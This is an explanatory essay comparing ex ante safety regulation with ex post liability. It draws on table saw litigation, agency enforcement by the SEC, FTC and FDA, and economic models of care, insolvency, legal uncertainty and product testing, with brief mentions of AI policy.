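# Ex post enforcement or ex ante rules: which makes firms invest more in safety

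## The two approaches and how to compare them

Governments have two main ways of making firms careful. Under ex ante rules, they tell firms in advance what precautions to take, through standards, licences and required reports. Under ex post enforcement, they leave the precautions to the firm and pursue it after something has gone wrong. Most countries use both, in proportions that vary considerably between industries, and scholars have argued for decades about which leads firms to spend more on safety.

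People now debate the same choice for artificial intelligence. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for legislators (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), reports that US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. The first of the primer's seven design questions is whether to prevent harms or respond to them. Laws aimed at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, are recent, so most of the evidence on how firms respond comes from older industries.

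### A saw guard and a lawsuit

Table saws show the difference because American law has dealt with them in both ways. *Woodworking machinery requirements*, part of the federal workplace safety regulations in the eCFR, requires every hand-fed circular ripsaw to have a hood that completely encloses the part of the blade above the table and above the wood. The hood must automatically adjust to the thickness of the wood, and a hard steel spreader behind the blade must keep the wood from squeezing it. An employer who runs the saw without its hood breaks the rule immediately, even if no one is hurt. This is an ex ante rule because the duty exists before any harm occurs.

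In ex post enforcement, an agency, an attorney general or a private plaintiff acts under a general law after alleged harm or misconduct. In April 2005, Carlos Osorio, who worked for a flooring contractor, was cutting a piece of wood on a $179 Ryobi saw when his left hand slipped into the blade. He sued the manufacturer. His main witness was Stephen Gass, the inventor of SawStop, a device that senses flesh and stops the blade at once. Gass testified that he had shown the device to Ryobi in 2000 and that it would add less than $150 to the price of a saw. The jury awarded Osorio $1.5 million, and an appeals court upheld the award in October 2011 in *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc.* (Torruella, 2011). The jury did not need a regulation requiring such a device to find against Ryobi.

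The comparison is imperfect because the hood rule binds employers, while Osorio sued a manufacturer. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) tried to write an ex ante rule for manufacturers. It began work in 2011, and in 2017 proposed that a saw should cut no more than 3.5 mm into a test probe approaching the blade at one metre per second. It withdrew the proposal in September 2025 without issuing a final rule (Federal Register, 2025). The CPSC's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly Unsupported and Anti Competitive Rulemakings* lists unnecessary costs and restrictions on consumer choice among its reasons for abandoning a batch of proposals. Osorio waited six and a half years for his appeal ruling, but fourteen years of rulemaking produced nothing that bound a saw maker, so ex ante regulation does not always take effect before ex post enforcement.

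Ex post enforcement can also affect safety before an injury occurs. A verdict could not undo Osorio's injury, but it can change what Ryobi and its competitors expect to pay for the next one, and so what they build now. Curl and Rozenshtein therefore treat liability as a mixture of response and prevention. They also point out that the two approaches place the initial burden on different people. Under advance rules, developers pay for compliance first and usually pass the cost on to customers. Under ex post enforcement, victims bear the losses first and then have to seek compensation, which may be slow and expensive. People whose losses are too small to justify a lawsuit may never recover them.

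### Strict liability, negligence and reasonable care

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, and it comes in two basic forms. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it took less than reasonable care. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), the injured person ordinarily has to prove that the defendant owed a duty and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury the law recognises. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. If a demolition company takes every sensible precaution and its explosives still crack a neighbour's wall, it has to pay under strict liability but not under negligence.

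*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of the economics of liability, describes negligence as the dominant form. Courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives. Under strict liability, a judge needs to know only how much harm the firm did. Under negligence, the judge must also work out how much care the firm should have taken and compare it with the care it took, which is difficult when the technology is new.

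Product liability combines elements of strict liability and negligence. The law usually describes it as strict because the injured buyer need not prove that the seller was careless. But the buyer must prove that the product was defective, and when the complaint concerns a design, this involves much of the same inquiry as negligence. Massachusetts juries weigh how grave and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was mechanically feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had for the product and the consumer. The distinction between strict liability and negligence still affected Osorio's award. The jury found him 35 percent at fault for his accident, but he kept the whole award because it had also found Ryobi liable for breach of an implied warranty, a claim that in Massachusetts works much like strict liability.

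"Reasonable care" is a general standard, whereas the hood requirement is a precise rule. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a judge or agency decides what a standard requires afterwards, when applying it to what somebody did. Rules typically cost more to create, but standards cost more to use because each firm has to work out what the law will require and each adjudicator has to work it out again. Kaplow argues that firms are more likely to follow a rule when they can cheaply find out what it means for them. Writing a precise rule therefore makes sense where thousands of workshops cut timber in much the same way every day, but is harder to justify for a situation that is rare or that nobody understands yet.

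Standards also leave firms unsure what the law requires. In August 2012, less than a year after Osorio's appeal, an Illinois jury found for Ryobi in a similar suit over a saw without flesh-sensing technology (Wheeler 2014, *SawStop Table Saw Litigation*). An appeals court later reversed that result, so the two verdicts are weaker evidence of inconsistency than they seem. Still, at the end of 2012 a saw maker had one verdict for the manufacturer, one against, and no numerical limit to design to, which the abandoned 3.5 mm limit would have provided.

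*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates how detailed a law is from when that detail is supplied, so "ex ante" and "ex post" are not synonyms for "precise" and "vague". The eCFR's *General requirements for all machines* includes both precise and vague duties. If a fan's blades are less than seven feet above the floor, their guard may have no opening wider than half an inch. For other machines, where no specific standard exists, the guard must keep every part of the operator's body out of the danger zone, and the employer must work out how. Both duties are ex ante, since they apply before anyone gets hurt.

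### How three agencies mix the two

Hardly any real regime uses only one approach, and that may be sensible. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1984) finds that using both together generally works better than using either alone. Three American agencies combine the two in quite different ways.

In the crypto market, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforced an old ex ante duty, the requirement in 1930s securities statutes that issuers and trading platforms register. Whether the statutes cover a given crypto token usually depends on a test from a 1946 Supreme Court case, which looks for an investment of money in a common enterprise with profits expected from other people's efforts. The trading platform Coinbase asked the SEC in 2022 to write rules adapted to digital assets. The SEC sued Coinbase in June 2023 for operating without registration,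 and rejected its request that December in a single paragraph. In January 2025 an appeals court found that explanation inadequate but declined to order the agency to begin rulemaking (Ambro, *Coinbase, Inc. v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, 2025). Critics call defining duties through individual cases instead of published rules "regulation by enforcement". Venable's *New Paradigm for Crypto Assets* (2026) notes that the SEC acknowledged this criticism in *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026), guidance it issued with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission after the main enforcement years.

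The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices data security under a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It typically accuses a company of "unreasonable" security after hackers have stolen customers' data. Most such cases end in a consent order, a settlement in which the company accepts binding duties, usually without admitting fault. The order may require a written security programme and regular outside assessments for up to twenty years. The company is then subject to its own detailed ex ante rule, while its competitors remain under the general standard.

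The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looks like the most traditional ex ante regulator of the three. It publishes manufacturing rules for drugs, inspects factories, and sends a warning letter when it finds significant violations, so that the firm can correct them before the agency takes formal action. But many of those rules call for "adequate" or "appropriate" measures, so part of what they require becomes clear only at inspection.

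| Agency and subject | When the duty gets its content | When the agency acts | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC, crypto registration | Statutes from the 1930s set the duty; individual cases settle which tokens it covers | After a token sale or the launch of a platform | Alleged failure to register; investors need not have lost money |
| FTC, data security | A general statute sets the duty; cases settle what is "reasonable", and an order then gives one firm the details | Usually after a breach or a misleading promise, then for the life of the order | Alleged unreasonable security or deception; later, any violation of the order |
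| FDA, drug manufacturing | Published rules, before production, with some detail left to inspectors | At inspections, during production | A significant violation; patients need not have come to harm |

The SEC and the FDA can both act before anyone is injured. When crypto firms complained of ex post treatment, they meant that they had learned their duty too late, which is a different complaint from Ryobi's. These two kinds of delay may affect spending differently. A firm that knows its duty but doubts that anyone will enforce it can save money by ignoring it, while a firm that expects enforcement but cannot tell what its duty is may spend heavily on the wrong thing or on lawyers.

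### Investment, disclosure and litigation

Safety investment is the money or staff time a firm spends, or the delay it accepts, to lower the chance or size of harm. It is the main outcome to compare, but a law can also change what firms disclose and what they fight in court, and both in turn affect safety.

Disclosure covers what a company tells regulators, customers and the public about its risks and accidents, and it depends on what the company chooses to find out. Required reports disclose facts before anything goes wrong, whereas the prospect of a lawsuit can discourage a company from studying a hazard because the study could be used as evidence against it.

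Litigation uses money that firms could have spent on precautions, and it can also affect which precautions they take. Osorio alleged that the big saw makers had refused to adopt SawStop because they shared an understanding that if one of them did, the others would face greater liability for not doing so. If he was right, the threat of liability was holding back a device that would have saved his hand, though his jury also heard testimony that Ryobi was developing flesh-detection technology in a joint venture with competitors. Firms also sometimes go to court to seek rules rather than escape them, as Coinbase did.

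### Why safety investment is hard to measure

Researchers infer companies' investment in safety from other measures, because companies seldom publish what they spend on it and many could not calculate the figure. For example, an engineer who stiffens the frame of a saw makes it both safer and better at cutting, and accountants don't divide her salary between the two. Postponing a launch also costs money, but it produces no invoice.

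Injury counts are an imperfect measure of how much a firm invests in safety, even though preventing injuries is usually the purpose of that investment. Injuries also depend on how careful users are and how many machines are in use, so a saw maker can reduce them by selling fewer saws. Serious accidents are rare enough that one company's record over a few years may be mostly luck. Where firms compile the figures themselves, harsher penalties might reduce reporting without reducing injuries.

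Emissions are better in this respect, because instruments can record them continuously. But they also vary with output, and a factory with low emissions may still have neglected the valve that prevents an explosion. In software, researchers can use the dates of security updates to measure how quickly a firm fixes known flaws. They cannot see the flaws that careful design avoided, so a firm that did this work early can appear to do less than one that constantly issues patches.

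Asset prices are an even less direct measure of what firms do about safety. In an event study, researchers compare an asset's price after an announcement with the price its history predicts. The gap is roughly what investors think the new law or lawsuit will cost the firm. The price falls whether investors expect the firm to take expensive precautions or to pay fines and legal bills without taking any.

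These measures miss some kinds of care, such as Shavell's example of how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. Courts cannot readily include this in a standard of due care because they cannot observe it, and researchers cannot count it. Strict liability still gives the driver a reason to check, since he pays for any crash he causes. Studies that count only visible precautions will therefore tend to understate the effect of strict liability and make detailed rules look better by comparison.

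Even a perfect measure of spending would not show which law was better, because firms can spend too much on care. In Shavell's notation, *x* is spending on care, *p(x)* is the probability of an accident given that spending, and *h* is the harm if one happens. The best level of care for society minimizes the total, *x + p(x)h*. Beyond that level, another dollar of care prevents less than a dollar of expected harm. Suppose the brake costs $150, Gass's upper figure, and the true cost of an injury like Osorio's is the jury's $1.5 million. The brake is then worth fitting if it prevents at least one such injury for every 10,000 saws. If the true cost were $150,000, it would have to prevent at least one for every 1,000.

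Precautions can have drawbacks besides price. Gass conceded under cross-examination that his device could trigger without anyone touching the blade, particularly in wet or pressure-treated wood, and the evidence suggested that a saw built around it would be larger and heavier. Torruella mentions an earlier case about a bullet-resistant vest that covered less of the body than other models but was cooler and easier to move in. That court rejected the claim that the design was defective, reasoning that a manufacturer need not sell only the safest version of its product.

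## Economic models of how much care firms take

Most economic models of accidents assume that a firm minimizes its own costs and takes accidents into account only because it may have to pay for them. If it must pay for all the harm it causes, it chooses its spending on care, *x*, to minimize *x + p(x)h*, where *p(x)* is the probability of an accident and *h* is the harm. Shavell uses the same sum for the cost to society, so the firm takes the amount of care that is best for society without a rule requiring it. Most of the theory is about why firms don't pay for all the harm they cause, and whether rules can correct for this.

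### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose a company owns a fuel depot and is strictly liable for fire damage to its neighbours. A fire would do $100 million of damage to them. The company can spend nothing, $2 million, $4 million or $8 million on fire safety, with diminishing returns.

| Spending on care | Chance of a fire | Total cost to society | Expected cost to an owner with $60m in assets | Expected cost to a rich owner liable for 40% of fires |
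|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $10m | $6.0m | $4.0m |
| $2m | 6% | $8m | $5.6m | $4.4m |
| $4m | 3% | $7m | $5.8m | $5.2m |
| $8m | 2% | $10m | $9.2m | $8.8m |

Society does best when the owner spends $4 million on care, because care and expected damage then total $7 million. An owner that is certain to pay in full faces the same costs as society, so it also chooses $4 million.

An owner with only $60 million in assets can't lose more than that in a fire. Raising spending on care from $2 million to $4 million lowers the probability of a fire by three percentage points. That extra $2 million reduces society's expected loss by $3 million but the owner's by only $1.8 million, so the owner spends only $2 million on care.

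The owner in the last column could pay the whole $100 million, but courts would hold it liable for only 40 percent of the fires it caused, perhaps because victims often can't prove where a fire began. Each fire therefore costs it $40 million on average. Its first $2 million of care would save it only $1.6 million, so it spends nothing.

Now suppose there is no liability, and a regulator requires every depot to spend $4 million on safety. Inspectors visit a fifth of the depots and always notice a violation. An owner that ignores the rule saves $4 million and runs a one-in-five risk of a fine, so the fine has to be above $20 million to deter this. An owner worth less than that couldn't pay it, so the regulator would have to inspect more often or close depots that break the rule.

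Liability makes the rule much cheaper to enforce. The owner with $60 million in assets would already spend $2 million, and complying would have a net cost of only $0.2 million, so a fine slightly above $1 million is enough. For the owner who is liable for 40 percent of fires, the fine has to exceed $6 million.

Regulators also make mistakes. If the regulator sets the requirement too low, at $2 million, and there is no liability, every owner spends $2 million and each depot costs society $8 million instead of $7 million. If owners are also liable, the one that expects to pay in full still spends $4 million. The rule doesn't change what the owner with $60 million spends, but it raises the spending of the owner liable for 40 percent of fires from nothing to $2 million.

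All of this depends on compliance not being a defence. If meeting the $2 million requirement protected owners from lawsuits, the owner that would have spent $4 million would spend only $2 million. Liability also can't correct a rule that is too strict. If the regulator demands $8 million, every owner spends $8 million, and society is no better off than if nobody had taken any precautions.

### Shavell's four determinants

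*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four considerations that decide whether liability or regulation controls a risk better. The depot example includes two of them, whether the firm could pay for the harm and whether anyone would sue. The other two are whether firms or the authorities know more about the risk, and how much each system costs to run.

A regulator needs to know most of the figures in the table to arrive at $4 million, whereas strict liability leaves the calculation to the owner, who presumably knows the depot. Shavell gives the example of a man who cuts down a tree in his backyard and hits his neighbour's garage. No authority could know the odds of that accident for that particular tree. But an authority can fairly easily find out how to pasteurize milk safely, and for many health and environmental risks an agency's doctors and ecologists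 may understand the danger better than the firm does.

A firm that underestimates the risk of an accident can decide to take no precautions even if it is liable for the harm. Suppose a firm is certain to pay in full for any fire but thinks fires are a third as likely as they are. It expects to lose $3.3 million if it takes no precautions and $4 million in total if it spends $2 million on them, so it spends nothing. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find a similar problem with Pigouvian taxes, which charge a firm for the harm its activity imposes on others. AI developers disagree about how risky their systems are, and the regulator can't observe what each developer believes, so no such tax leads all of them to the best decision. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* proposes that the regulator first choose between immediate release and restricted testing,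 then use the test results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system.

The chance of a lawsuit depends largely on whether victims can trace the harm to its source. Shavell's example is a lung cancer that might come from the patient's workplace, from medical x-rays or from neither. Harm may also take decades to appear, or be spread across so many victims that none has a reason to sue.

*A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) points out that authorities usually check compliance with a regulation whether or not harm occurs, while a negligence case arises only after an accident. Among 100 depots spending $4 million each, about three would burn, whereas the regulator would inspect twenty. But a lawsuit over $100 million of damage costs far more than an inspection, so regulation could easily be cheaper to enforce here.

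Shavell tentatively suggests that societies have chosen fairly sensibly by these criteria, since they mostly leave ordinary accidents to liability and regulate dams, explosives and carcinogens. He concedes that interest groups also influence the choice and that actual practice fits the criteria only very roughly.

### The judgment-proof problem

A firm is judgment proof if it can't pay all the damages a court finds it liable for. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses what happens when a firm's assets are smaller than the harm it could do. The firm need not be small, since the depot owner has $60 million and a much larger company would be in the same position if it could cause a large enough disaster.

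Higher damages don't help with this owner, who would lose only $60 million even if a court awarded $500 million. They could work on the rich owner who is liable for only 40 percent of fires. If courts multiplied that owner's damages by two and a half, it would again expect to pay $100 million per fire on average, provided it had $250 million to lose.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, treat a cap on what a firm can pay and a reduced chance of paying as separate problems with different effects. The difference is clearest when care makes accidents less severe instead of less frequent. For example, a wall might reduce the damage from a fire from $200 million to $100 million. An owner with $60 million would lose everything either way and so has no reason to build it. An owner who could pay in full but had a 40 percent chance of being held liable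 would save an average of $40 million per fire. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2005), in *Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, likewise find that the effect of limited assets depends on whether care reduces the probability of an accident, its size or both.

Some economists have argued that judgment-proof firms may take enough care, or even too much. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) attributes the best-known version of this argument to a 1990 article by Beard, who argued that when an accident would bankrupt a firm, the money it spends on care is money it might have lost anyway. Consider a firm that owns a depot and has $48 million. If it spends nothing on care, it expects to lose $4.8 million. If it spends $2 million and still has $48 million at stake, its expected cost is $4.88 million, so it doesn't take the precaution. But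 if the $2 million comes out of the $48 million, the firm has only $46 million left to lose, and its expected cost falls to $4.76 million, which makes the precaution worthwhile.

van ’t Veld and colleagues reply that sensible shareholders would never leave spare money in the company for victims to claim. They would pay it out as dividends. Each dollar spent on care then costs the shareholders a full dollar, and the original conclusion returns: a firm with too few assets takes too little care. They establish this for firms financed entirely by shareholders, so it doesn't settle the matter for companies with large debts.

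Their reply also implies that a firm can choose to be judgment proof. When the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 was about to remove the effective dollar limits on liability for spills, some shippers prepared to divide their fleets into companies owning one ship each. A Texas trader offered to own refiners' oil until it arrived, and take on the liability, for at least 10 cents a barrel. Liability can shift a dangerous activity to the firms least able to pay for an accident.

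One remedy is to require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets or insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that such requirements can improve care but may also exclude firms whose activities are worth having. Insurance helps if the insurer can see how careful the firm is. An insurer that could inspect the depot would charge about $6 million a year for full cover if the owner spent $2 million on care, and about $3 million if it spent $4 million, so the owner would choose $4 million. An insurer that couldn't observe this spending would have to charge the same premium whatever the amount, so the owner would spend nothing on care, which is worse than if it had no insurance.

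### Joint use of rules and liability

Shavell's model of using liability and regulation together starts from the fact that regulators oversee many firms and can't write a separate rule for each. Each firm knows how much harm it could do, *h*, while the regulator knows only how harm varies across the industry. All firms have assets *y* and face a probability *q* of a lawsuit if they do harm. Under liability, a firm behaves as if the harm were *q* times the smaller of *h* and *y*. The best single standard is the level of care that suits a firm of average danger, which is too strict for the safest firms and too lax for the most dangerous.

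In Shavell's numerical example, the harm a firm could cause ranges from $10,000 to $100,000, with every level equally common. Care is cheap and very effective, so firms need to spend little on it. If regulation is the only tool, the best standard requires firms to spend $86.12 on care.

| Firms' assets and chance of a lawsuit | Better tool if used alone | Best standard alongside liability | Firms whose care the standard raises |
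|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | Liability | $70 | Those that could do less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 and 65% | Liability | $76 | Those that could do less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 and 50% | Regulation | $86.12 | All of them |

Where firms' assets and the chance of a lawsuit are high, the regulator can set a lower standard. The more dangerous firms exceed it anyway because they fear lawsuits, and the safest firms avoid some unnecessary expense. When assets and the chance of a lawsuit are low enough, no firm exceeds the standard, so liability adds no further care.

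Shavell then supposes that the regulator knows the size of an extra harm that firms can only guess at. The extra harm could be zero, $10,000 or $20,000, and all firms assume it is $10,000. For firms with assets of $80,000 and a 90 percent chance of a lawsuit, the best standard alongside liability is $70 if their assumption is right and $81 if the extra harm is $20,000. If there is no extra harm, firms are already more careful than they need to be, and the regulator should require nothing. Shavell assumes that the regulator can't tell firms what it knows because the information is too complex or technical. Where it can, publishing the information might partly replace the rule.

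### Uncertainty about what courts require

Under a negligence rule, even the depot owner with $60 million in assets will spend $4 million on safety if everybody knows that courts require it. Spending that amount removes its liability completely, so its total cost is $4 million, whereas spending $2 million would leave it with an expected cost of $5.6 million. A clear negligence standard can therefore overcome a moderate shortage of assets, which strict liability can't. In this example, any owner with more than $40 million in assets will meet the standard.

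The result depends on the standard being clear. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), an FTC working paper, shows that uncertainty about the standard has two opposing effects. A careless firm may escape liability, which encourages it to take less care. But extra care improves a firm's chance of escaping liability, which encourages it to take more care than it should.

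The depot example can show both. Suppose a rich owner can also spend $5 million, which lowers the chance of a fire to 2.6 percent. If the owner spends $4 million, the best level for society, it has an even chance of being found negligent after a fire. Courts are fairly predictable in the first pair of columns and less predictable in the second.

| Spending on care | Chance of a negligence finding, predictable courts | Owner's expected cost | Chance of a negligence finding, unpredictable courts | Owner's expected cost |
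|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100% | $10.0m | 60% | $6.0m |
| $2m | 100% | $8.0m | 55% | $5.3m |
| $4m | 50% | $5.5m | 50% | $5.5m |
| $5m | 5% | $5.1m | 48% | $6.2m |
| $8m | 0% | $8.0m | 40% | $8.8m |

The owner spends $5 million on care when courts are predictable, because the last million almost eliminates its risk of liability. It spends only $2 million when courts are unpredictable, since more care barely reduces that risk.

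Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, turned this into a general result: small enough uncertainty leads to too much care, and large enough uncertainty to too little. Craswell and Calfee had already proved the part about excessive care for errors spread evenly around the right standard. At the best level of care, *x\**, a firm compares two quantities:

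*C′(x\*)[1 − R(x\*)]* and *A(x\*)q(x\*)*

Here *C′* is the cost of a little more care, *R* is the chance that a court would find the firm negligent, *A* is the expected cost of accidents, and *q* is how quickly *R* falls as care increases. The firm takes too little care if the first quantity is larger, and too much if the second is larger. When courts are very unpredictable, *q* is close to zero, so the first quantity is larger and the firm takes too little care. Kolstad and colleagues expected this to be the case for new technologies such as genetic engineering.

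The result also depends on how courts calculate damages. Calfee and Craswell compare full damages with a system in which a negligent firm pays only for the additional harm caused by its lack of care. Under the second system, a firm that narrowly misses the standard owes almost nothing, so it has no reason to leave a margin of safety, and uncertainty can only reduce care. The traditional advice is to multiply damages by one over the probability of punishment. Calfee and Craswell argue that this multiplier is too large under full damages, and that courts should reduce damages instead where firms are already too careful.

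These calculations assume that firms care only about average costs. In an appendix, Calfee and Craswell show that risk aversion strengthens the tendency to take too much care. Bolt and Espinola-Arredondo, in *Does Ambiguity Matter for Ex Ante Regulation and Ex Post Liability?*, argue that managers have more to fear from bankruptcy than shareholders do, because it damages their reputation and may leave them out of work. In their model, greater uncertainty leads such managers to spend more on precautions, sometimes more than is good for society. Kolstad and colleagues' opposite prediction may therefore depend on who makes the decision and how that person feels about risk.

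### Adding a rule to uncertain liability

Kolstad and colleagues then add a minimum standard that every firm knows and obeys. In their model this always increases care, so it helps when firms were taking too little and does harm when they were taking too much. The best minimum is generally lower than the level of care the regulator wants.

The depot example with unpredictable courts shows why. The regulator now sets the legal minimum at $2 million, which the owner was already spending. In the model, the owner concludes that no court will accept less than the minimum and raises its estimate of what a court will demand. Its chance of being found negligent rises from 50 to about 91 percent if it spends $4 million, and to 100 percent if it spends $2 million. Spending $4 million now has an expected cost of $6.7 million, compared with $8 million for spending $2 million, so the owner doubles its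 spending to $4 million although the rule requires only $2 million.

I would not rely heavily on that last step, and Kolstad and colleagues acknowledge that their results hinge on what they assume about it.

An owner might equally take the rule as a sign that $2 million would satisfy most juries, and so not spend more. Kolstad and colleagues reply that no court treats compliance with an agency's standard as a complete defence to negligence, but even a partial defence could weaken the effect.

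Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found a gap in that paper's proof. In the original model, the same unknown facts determine both how much harm an accident causes and how much care the court demands. The average harm in cases the firm loses may therefore differ from the average across all accidents, but the proof uses the average across all accidents. Ewerhart and Schmitz close the gap by assuming that courts award damages equal to the harm expected in advance, and that the chance of an accident doesn't depend on the facts that shape the court's view. They call these assumptions mild, but courts ordinarily award damages for the harm that actually occurred, so the repaired proof applies to a somewhat idealised legal system.

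Uncertainty also helps explain why companies such as Coinbase ask for rules. The depot owner's expected cost was $5.3 million with unpredictable courts and no minimum standard. It would be better off with a clear rule that required $5 million of care and protected it from lawsuits, even though it would spend two and a half times as much on safety. Baker and Raskolnikov argue more generally, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, that large, well-advised companies will accept less favourable rules if the rules are clear.

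### Court errors and useful activity

In the models so far, every firm stays in business and chooses only how much care to take. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, consider firms that may decide not to operate because courts make mistakes. In their model, some firms are safe and gain nothing from extra precautions, while others are unsafe and ought to take them. After an accident, a court can see whether a firm took precautions but may misjudge whether it needed to.

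The main illustration is a nuclear power plant. Suppose that a safe design has a 5 percent chance of a $100 million accident whatever the company does, and that courts would wrongly blame the company in 40 percent of cases. The company's expected liability is then $2 million. If the plant would earn the company $1.5 million, it will neither build the plant nor spend $4 million on useless precautions to protect itself. But if the plant is worth $12 million to society before counting accidents, society loses a net benefit of $7 million. A regulator could prevent this by certifying the design as safe in advance and limiting the company's liability.

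Schwartzstein and Shleifer's argument for regulation depends on both court errors and a benefit to society that the company can't capture. Without that benefit, they find that strict liability with damages equal to the harm gives the best result and regulation has no role. They count a broad range of such benefits, including new drugs, energy independence and jobs for people who would otherwise claim welfare.

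They also ask when compliance should end liability completely. If the regulator never mistakes an unsafe design for a safe one, compliance should always end liability. If the regulator does make such mistakes, compliance should end liability only where the activity is worth having even from an unsafe firm that takes no precautions. They think some very valuable drugs might qualify, but cars and aeroplanes would not. Where the activity is less valuable, firms that comply should still pay damages, but at a reduced level.

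This argument supports regulation but does little to show that regulation makes firms spend more on safety. An unsafe firm that the regulator wrongly certifies takes no precautions, and society accepts that loss in exchange for having more firms in operation.

### Combining approval, withdrawal and liability

Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, model safety decisions over time. A firm first pays to test a product whose safety is unknown, then either abandons it or launches it. After launch, more evidence arrives until the firm or a regulator withdraws the product. The test results are public, so the firm can't hide them. Left alone, the firm would launch immediately without testing and never withdraw the product, because it earns the same profit whether the product is safe or not.

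Liability for the full harm leads the firm to make the right decision at every stage if a good product is worth nothing to anyone but the firm. When other people also benefit from a good product, full liability makes the firm abandon testing too early, launch too late and withdraw too soon, so a government with no other tool should set liability below the full harm.

Henry and colleagues compare a withdrawal order with a liability charge that would remove the product from the market at the same point. The firm tests for longer before giving up on the product if it faces the order, because liability reduces its expected earnings from a launch.

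A regulator that controls both approval and withdrawal doesn't control how long the firm keeps testing. When the benefit to others is small, the firm tests too much, since it would collect the profit from an approved product without paying for the harm. Adding liability discourages the excess testing and produces the best outcome at every stage. When the benefit to others is large, the firm tests too little. The government should then eliminate liability and make both approval and withdrawal more lenient than would otherwise be ideal.

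Henry and colleagues think the model fits what governments do. Makers of ordinary products need little advance approval but face a serious threat of liability, while new drugs go through long clinical trials and their makers rarely face liability. This pattern is consistent with the model, but it doesn't show that either industry has the right mix of advance approval and liability.

Sometimes important evidence appears only after an activity has begun, when it is expensive to undo. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study this case and identify conditions in which a regulator should commit not to reopen its decision, so adding a later review to an earlier one is not always useful.

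### Which assumptions decide the ranking

In the depot example, the owner's spending on safety under strict liability alone depends on how much it expects to lose per fire. If it expects to lose more than about $67 million, it spends the right amount, $4 million. Between $50 million and $67 million it spends $2 million, and below $50 million it spends nothing. In that last case, a rule is an improvement if the regulator requires $2 million or $4 million, but not if it requires $8 million. Whether liability or a rule works better therefore depends on whether the shortfall in the owner's expected payments does more harm than the regulator's error.

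Liability looks better when some firms could do far more harm than others, because a single standard fits them badly. If firms differ mainly in wealth, a minimum standard becomes more useful, since liability fails to deter the poorest. Bolt and Espinola-Arredondo describe a 2000 paper by Schmitz which finds that combining liability with a standard is best when wealth varies and enough firms are poor, even if courts can award punitive damages.

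Under a negligence rule, how uncertain the legal standard is matters more than whether it is uncertain at all. Uncertainty can lead firms to spend too much or too little on care, depending on whether another dollar of care would noticeably improve a firm's chances in court and on how much its managers fear losing.

The ranking also depends on the goal. If the goal is to make firms spend as much as possible on safety, a strict and well-enforced rule always ranks first. A rule requiring $8 million makes every depot owner spend more than any form of liability considered here would, but it leaves society $3 million worse off per depot than a rule requiring $4 million.

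## Models of what firms find out, disclose and contest

The depot owner knew how likely a fire was and what each precaution would achieve. Most firms have to pay to learn this, and what they learn may help someone sue them. A firm may therefore prefer not to look for hazards, even if it would willingly fix any it found.

### Whether to run a test

Suppose a company is about to launch a home battery, and its design has a one-in-five chance of having a flaw that would cause $100 million of fire damage. A $1 million test would show for certain whether the flaw exists. A $25 million redesign would reduce the damage to $40 million.

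Without the test, the expected damage is $20 million, and a redesign isn't worth its cost. If the company tests the battery and redesigns it only when necessary, the average total cost is $14 million, including the test, so society is better off by $6 million.

The company's own costs depend on how often victims can prove that the battery started the fire. A fire leaves little of a battery to examine, so suppose victims succeed 60 percent of the time if the company has never tested the battery. A test report showing that the cells overheat would raise this to 90 percent, and a court could order the company to hand it over.

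| How often the company pays for the damage | Expected cost without the test | Expected cost with the test | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | $20m | $14m | Test |
| 60%, and the report stays secret | $12m | $10.8m | Test |
| 60% without a report, 90% with one | $12m | $13.2m | Don't test |
| 90% with or without a report | $18m | $13.2m | Test |

In the third row, the company avoids the test even though it would redesign the battery if it found a flaw. The redesign still leaves $40 million of damage, and the report makes the company more likely to pay for it. The company would avoid the test whenever the report raised the victims' success rate above 75 percent.

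Either keeping the report out of court or making it easier for victims to win without it would restore the incentive to test. The company is reluctant to test because of the gap between 60 and 90 percent, so harsher liability can lead to more testing if it also applies to firms that never tested. Some companies try to learn about a hazard without creating evidence, for example by having lawyers commission the report on a data breach, hoping legal privilege will protect it.

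### Strict liability, negligence and the value of knowing

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, asked whether liability leads firms to learn as much about their risks as they should. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, report his finding that strict liability does, and that firms then take the right amount of care. In the first row of the table, the company pays for all the harm, so the test saves the company the same amount as it saves society.

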